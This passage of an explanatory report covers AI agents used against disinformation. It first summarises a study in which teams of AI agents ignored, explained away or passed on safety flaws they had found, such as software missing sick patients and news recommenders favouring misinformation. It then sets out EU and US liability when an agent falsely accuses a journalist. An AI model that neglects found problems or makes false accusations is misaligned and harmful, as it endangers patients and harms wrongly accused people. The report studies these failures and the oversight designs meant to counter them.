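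Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else, explained much of the gap. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it missed sick patients. When they discovered the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Differences in how often agents tested the program, discovered the problem and fixed it accounted for 84% of the gap on this task.

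The other programming task is closer to disinformation. The agents built a system to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, half of which were misinformation, and the misinformation tended to attract the most views. With four of the five models, the teams' systems recommended 12 to 17 percentage points more misinformation than the single agents' systems, or roughly six to eight extra articles in the 50. With Mythos Preview, the gap was only three points. Diffusion of responsibility also appeared here, but it consistently explained the gap for only one model.

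Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable solution was for the project manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements and to name one agent as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents with every model. On the news task, it nearly did so with four models and closed only part of the gap with the fifth.

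These teams were building software, not moderating live posts, so the result may not carry over exactly. It does suggest that an operator shouldn't assume five agents in a row provide five checks. One checker should be responsible for the final action and able to block it, much as a human reviewer needs the power to refuse.

Such a checker could also save reviewers' time. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 actions, and a checker flags 80% of the mistakes and 5% of the correct actions. People then have 1,250 cases to read, which takes about 21 hours at one minute each, and 200 mistakes get through. Suppose a second checker shares most of the agent's blind spots and flags only 20% of the mistakes, along with the same 5% of correct actions. People then read 650 cases, and 800 mistakes get through. The second checker would look better to a manager who counted only the reviewers'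 hours. People have to audit a random sample of the actions each checker approved to tell the two apart.

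## Who is responsible when an agent acts wrongly?

Even an agent that passes its audits will sometimes act against the wrong person. Suppose an independent developer runs an agent built on an AI company's language model. A journalist posts a genuine video of a damaged power station, and the agent publicly replies that the video is foreign disinformation. The agent also reports the post, and the platform suspends the journalist's account.

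The journalist wants the account back, a retraction and compensation for lost work. What they can get depends on where they live and whom they ask:

| | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A retraction or damages under national defamation law | Damages for defamation, if the journalist can prove fault |
| Model company | Possibly the same, if a court treats the accusation as the company's own words | Possibly the same, but courts have barely tested this |
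| Platform | Reasons, an appeal, outside review, and compensation if it broke its legal duties | Little beyond what its own terms promise |
| State, if officials were involved | Reasons and a way to challenge a formal order | A court order or damages, if officials coerced the platform |

In the EU, the journalist's clearest rights are against the platform. In the US, the journalist will probably have to pursue whoever is responsible for the accusation.

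### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act mostly regulates companies that carry or store what users post. An agent's operator is normally just another user, so few of the duties in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022) reach the developer:

| Rule | What the platform must do | How it affects the agent's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | Let anyone report illegal content, and decide diligently and objectively | The form asks for a name, an email address and a statement of good faith |
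| Reasons | Explain a removal, demotion or suspension, and disclose any use of automation | No duty to explain anything to the journalist |
| Internal complaints | Accept free appeals for at least six months, and have qualified staff supervise the decisions | The operator can also appeal if the platform rejects its notice |
| Outside dispute bodies | Cooperate in good faith with a certified body, whose decisions are not binding | The operator can use these bodies too |
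| Trusted flaggers | Give priority to notices from organisations that a national regulator has approved | An approved operator must report accurately and publish yearly figures, and can lose the status |
| Misuse | After a warning, temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who often sends clearly unfounded ones | The operator can lose access to the notice system for a time |

The rules on notices cover only illegal content. Most false claims are legal, so the agent's report would usually be a complaint under the platform's own rules, and the developer might not have to give a name. The journalist still has a right to be told the reasons for the suspension and to appeal. But the platform has to identify whoever sent a notice only where this is "strictly necessary", so the journalist may never learn that the agent's report led to the suspension.

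The ban on purely automated decisions applies only to internal complaints, so software may still make the initial decision to suspend the account. For complaints, the Act requires only that qualified staff supervise the decision, and a platform might try to meet this requirement with a hurried human approval.

Platforms that are micro or small enterprises must accept notices and give reasons, but they are exempt from the other four rules in the table. The journalist may therefore have no formal appeal on these platforms.

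The operator's right to appeal could become a problem. An agent whose notices fail could automatically file a complaint about each one, and the platform's staff would have to supervise the decision on every complaint. The rule on misuse should limit this, but platforms seem to enforce it unevenly. Maynard adds up the largest platforms' own figures in the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* and counts about 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, but only 438 for unfounded notices. YouTube accounted for more than 90% of the complaint suspensions. The totals don't show how many people sent unfounded notices, but an operator has little reason to fear being suspended for them.

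The journalist can complain to a national regulator and seek compensation from the platform. However, compensation covers only losses caused by a breach of the Act, and a careful platform that makes an honest mistake may not have breached it. The journalist would have a stronger case if the platform had given no reasons or ignored the appeal.

If a state authority formally ordered the platform to act against illegal content, the platform must tell the journalist about the order, the reasons for it and how to challenge it. These rules don't apply to an informal referral from a government unit.

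EU data protection law may be more useful against the developer. Where it applies, the journalist can ask what personal data the developer holds about them and have false data corrected. But it has exceptions for purely personal activities and for journalism, and the developer might claim either.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has required some AI systems to identify themselves since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 but did not postpone these transparency duties.

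Under Article 50, the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it to tell them that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty falls on the developer because the developer built the agent and put it into service. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty covers AI bots on social media, and an agent should also disclose the person it acts for.

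That second disclosure would help the journalist more, because they need to know whom to hold responsible. But the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50 itself requires the system to reveal only that it is an AI.

The duty also applies more clearly to the agent's reply than to its report. The guidelines exclude machine-to-machine exchanges that are not meant to reach a person, so if only the platform's software processes the report, the agent probably doesn't have to identify itself in it. Even if an employee reads the report, submitting it through a one-way form may not count as an interaction.

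Under a separate rule, anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The review must at least include a fact-check, so spending six seconds on each correction would not be enough. A hobbyist who uses AI for purely personal purposes is exempt from this labelling rule, but not from the duty to design an agent that identifies itself.

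The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A fine would not compensate the journalist, and the agent could make a false accusation while complying with Article 50.

### How appeals work in practice

The journalist's easiest option is the platform's own complaint system. Maynard finds that the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45 million internal complaints for which they reported outcomes in the second half of 2025. The rate was 46% at TikTok and about 10% at YouTube.

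If the complaint fails, the journalist can go to an outside body such as the Appeals Centre. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content:

| Type of dispute | Share in which the Centre disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|
| Platform left reported content up | 63% |
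| Platform removed content | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | 35% |

The Centre can examine disputes over suspensions less often than any other kind. Users sent it more than 14,000 of these disputes, and over 5,000 were eligible, but it received enough material to decide fewer than 150. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, and others sent only the short biography from the user's profile. The Centre's chief executive said platforms often blame "operational limitations", according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*.

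When a platform sends the Centre nothing for 30 days, the Centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour. Default decisions made up 72% of its decisions. They don't establish that the platform was wrong, and the platform doesn't have to restore the account. The Centre took an average of 65 days to reach a decision, and by then the news about the power station would be old.

The 52% figure covers only the removals that reviewers see, so the platforms' overall error rate may be much lower. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, but only 1% of the others do, the reviewers receive 10,000 wrongful removals and 9,000 correct ones. They overturn 53% of the removals they see, although the platform's error rate is 10%.

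The real rate could also be higher than the appeals suggest, if people with good cases give up or never notice the removal. In addition, platforms decide which disputed content to hand over, and campaign groups send the Centre large batches about particular kinds of posts. The overturn rate is good evidence that a second review is worthwhile for people who appeal, but the platform would have to check a random sample of all its decisions to find its general error rate.

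Default decisions can distort the figures even more. Maynard reports that outside bodies ruled against platforms in 85.5% of the disputes they decided. That figure probably includes defaults, since the Appeals Centre's own rate rises from 59% to 88% when defaults count as losses for the platform.

There is little evidence on disinformation itself. The Centre agreed with the platform in all 12 misinformation removals it reviewed, but even if platforms were wrong in a fifth of such disputes, there would be a 7% chance of finding no errors in 12 cases. The Centre disagreed with 31% of the 310 decisions to leave reported misinformation up, so an agent's operator will sometimes have a good reason to appeal.

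### When US officials put pressure on a platform

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting free speech. It does not bind private companies, so a platform that wrongly suspends a journalist has not violated it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show in its feed can be protected speech.

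The journalist has a constitutional claim only if officials were responsible for the suspension. The Supreme Court made two important rulings on such claims in 2024.

In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the claim could go ahead, because officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the government dislikes. Officials may still criticise speech and try to persuade others to act. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages, so even a journalist who proves that an official coerced a company may receive no money.

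In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and several social media users said that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown a sufficient link between the officials' conduct and their injuries. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate these posts, and had done so before some of the contacts with officials. The Court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

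In the example, the journalist would therefore need evidence that officials caused this particular suspension and that they used coercion. An official who only forwards the agent's report is probably trying to persuade rather than coerce. The case would be harder to classify if an agent sent thousands of reports for an authority that could fine the platform, because the platform might feel threatened even if no report contained a threat.

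The *Murthy* litigation ended in March 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* describes it as a permanent ban on coercion by the Surgeon General and two federal agencies. Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* describes a narrower decree, which lasts ten years, applies to five platforms and protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the official accounts of Missouri and Louisiana. The agencies may still tell a platform that a post is wrong, as long as they do not threaten the platform. The journalist in the example was not a plaintiff, so the decree would not protect them.

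### Section 230 and an AI's own words

Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, generally protects online services from being held liable as the publisher of what someone else posts. It also protects them when they remove material they consider objectionable, if they act in good faith. In the example, Section 230 would usually protect the platform from liability both for hosting the agent's false reply and for suspending the journalist.

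The protection for publishers covers only information that someone else provides. In a post that appears in Spill's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that an AI company is potentially liable for what its model writes. The law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider, and an AI company helps create its model's answers.

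Courts have only begun to test this argument. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), a federal court in California considered advertising content that Meta's AI tools had helped produce. According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, platforms may lose Section 230 protection for such content if other courts follow the decision.

In the example, the developer could argue that the model company provided the accusation, while the company could point to the developer's instructions. Both could be partly right, because the phrase "in whole or in part" allows more than one provider. The developer's position looks weaker because they chose to run an agent that accuses strangers, while the company supplied a general model to thousands of customers. A platform that runs its own agent would find it especially hard to argue that the accusation was someone else's words.

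### Defamation suits over AI output

If Section 230 does not protect the company, the journalist must still prove defamation, which broadly means that someone communicated a false and damaging statement about them to another person and was sufficiently at fault. A public figure in the US must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

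PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six AI defamation suits in the US over two years. OpenAI won an early one in Georgia in May 2025, brought by the radio host Mark Walters. When a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, it falsely said that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI had warned users that the system could be wrong, and the journalist did not believe the answer. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to know this particular answer would probably be false.

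The activist Robby Starbuck has had more success against Google so far. He alleges that its AI tools generated false claims that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes and had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 2021. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026. Google had argued in its motion that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people or actual malice. It had not relied on Section 230.

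The decision lets the case continue but does not find Google liable. At this stage, a Delaware court asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed, and it must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Judge Adams therefore accepted, for now, Google AI outputs stating that the AI had given false information about Starbuck to 2.8 million users and that its makers had deliberately biased it against him. A chatbot's output about its own design is very weak evidence, and Starbuck will need much more to win.

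His warnings to Google may be more useful. He alleges that he wrote to its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements in the suit. If the right people at Google knew about the problem and did nothing, that could support a finding of actual malice.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has evidence of financial loss. It alleges that customers cancelled contracts after seeing false claims in Google's search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices. In *Defamation by chatbot*, Baughman describes the case as pending. She represents Starbuck, so she has an interest in how courts decide these questions.

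The Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction to stop Google from spreading false claims about two local publishers in its AI search summaries (UTS, 2026). The publishers had sent Google a formal demand to stop, but Google did not correct the summaries (ASIS International, 2026). In its preliminary ruling, the court held Google directly responsible for the claims and rejected the argument that users could check them for themselves. A journalist in Germany could therefore seek a similar injunction to stop a false accusation without waiting for a full trial.

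No defensive agent features in these cases, and an agent's public replies differ from a chatbot's answers in ways that matter:

- Anyone can read the agent's reply, so the journalist can show that other people saw it. Starbuck still has to find people who received each statement.
- The operator presents the reply as a correction. A warning that the AI may be mistaken would be less convincing as a defence, because the agent exists to tell people what is true.
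- The exact wording matters. "This post is misleading" may count as an opinion, while "this journalist works for Russia" is a factual claim that a court can test.
- If nobody reads the reply before it appears, nobody at the developer's end knows that it is false. This makes actual malice harder to prove, so US law could treat an operator that reviews nothing more leniently than one whose reviewer approved the reply despite serious doubts.

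A court might still decide that letting an agent accuse people without review is reckless. The journalist can strengthen the case by immediately sending evidence of the mistake to the developer and the model company. If the agent then repeats the accusation, the developer and the company will find it harder to claim they didn't know about the mistake.

The agent's private report is harder to challenge than its reply. Defamation requires communication to another person, and perhaps only the platform's software processed the report. The journalist might therefore be unable to sue over the false statement that led to the loss of their account.

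### When the journalist cannot find anyone responsible

All these claims are much harder to pursue if the operator is anonymous. The platform may know only a disposable email address. A US court can order it to reveal what it has, but courts also protect anonymous speakers. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court required a public figure to present substantial evidence of defamation before learning an anonymous critic's identity. The journalist may also spend more on finding the developer than the developer could pay in damages.

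Giving agents their own companies might not help. In July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new legal structure that would make autonomously run firms legal persons, according to Claims Journal (2026). The journalist could then sue the firm that ran the agent, but the firm's owners might keep almost no money in it. Requiring these firms to carry insurance would reduce this problem.

It is even harder to hold anyone responsible for covert state agents. A government that runs fake accounts will not voluntarily reveal whom its agent acts for. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and states are usually immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts. The covert American accounts operated for almost five years before platforms removed them in the summer of 2022, and Meta did not publicly link them to individuals associated with the US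 military until that November.

Even if the journalist knows who operated the agent, they may lack evidence. They would need the version of the post that the agent read, the operator's instructions, the model version, the sources the agent consulted and the text of its report. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for these records because its answer may change. If the developer deletes them after 30 days, they may be gone before the platform answers the first appeal.

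The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but those rules do not apply until December 2027 and may not cover the agent even then. The high-risk category includes systems intended to influence elections or voting, but an operator would probably argue that an agent correcting false claims is not intended to do that.

Finally, some people never learn that an agent has acted against them. EU platforms must tell users when they demote a post, and since March 2026 the Appeals Centre has accepted disputes about demotion. The six-month period for a complaint begins only when the platform informs the user, so a user who is never informed keeps the right to appeal but has no reason to use it. The US has no general law that requires platforms to tell users about demotion. Neither the EU nor the US requires anyone to tell the people who would otherwise have seen the journalist's video that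 it was demoted.
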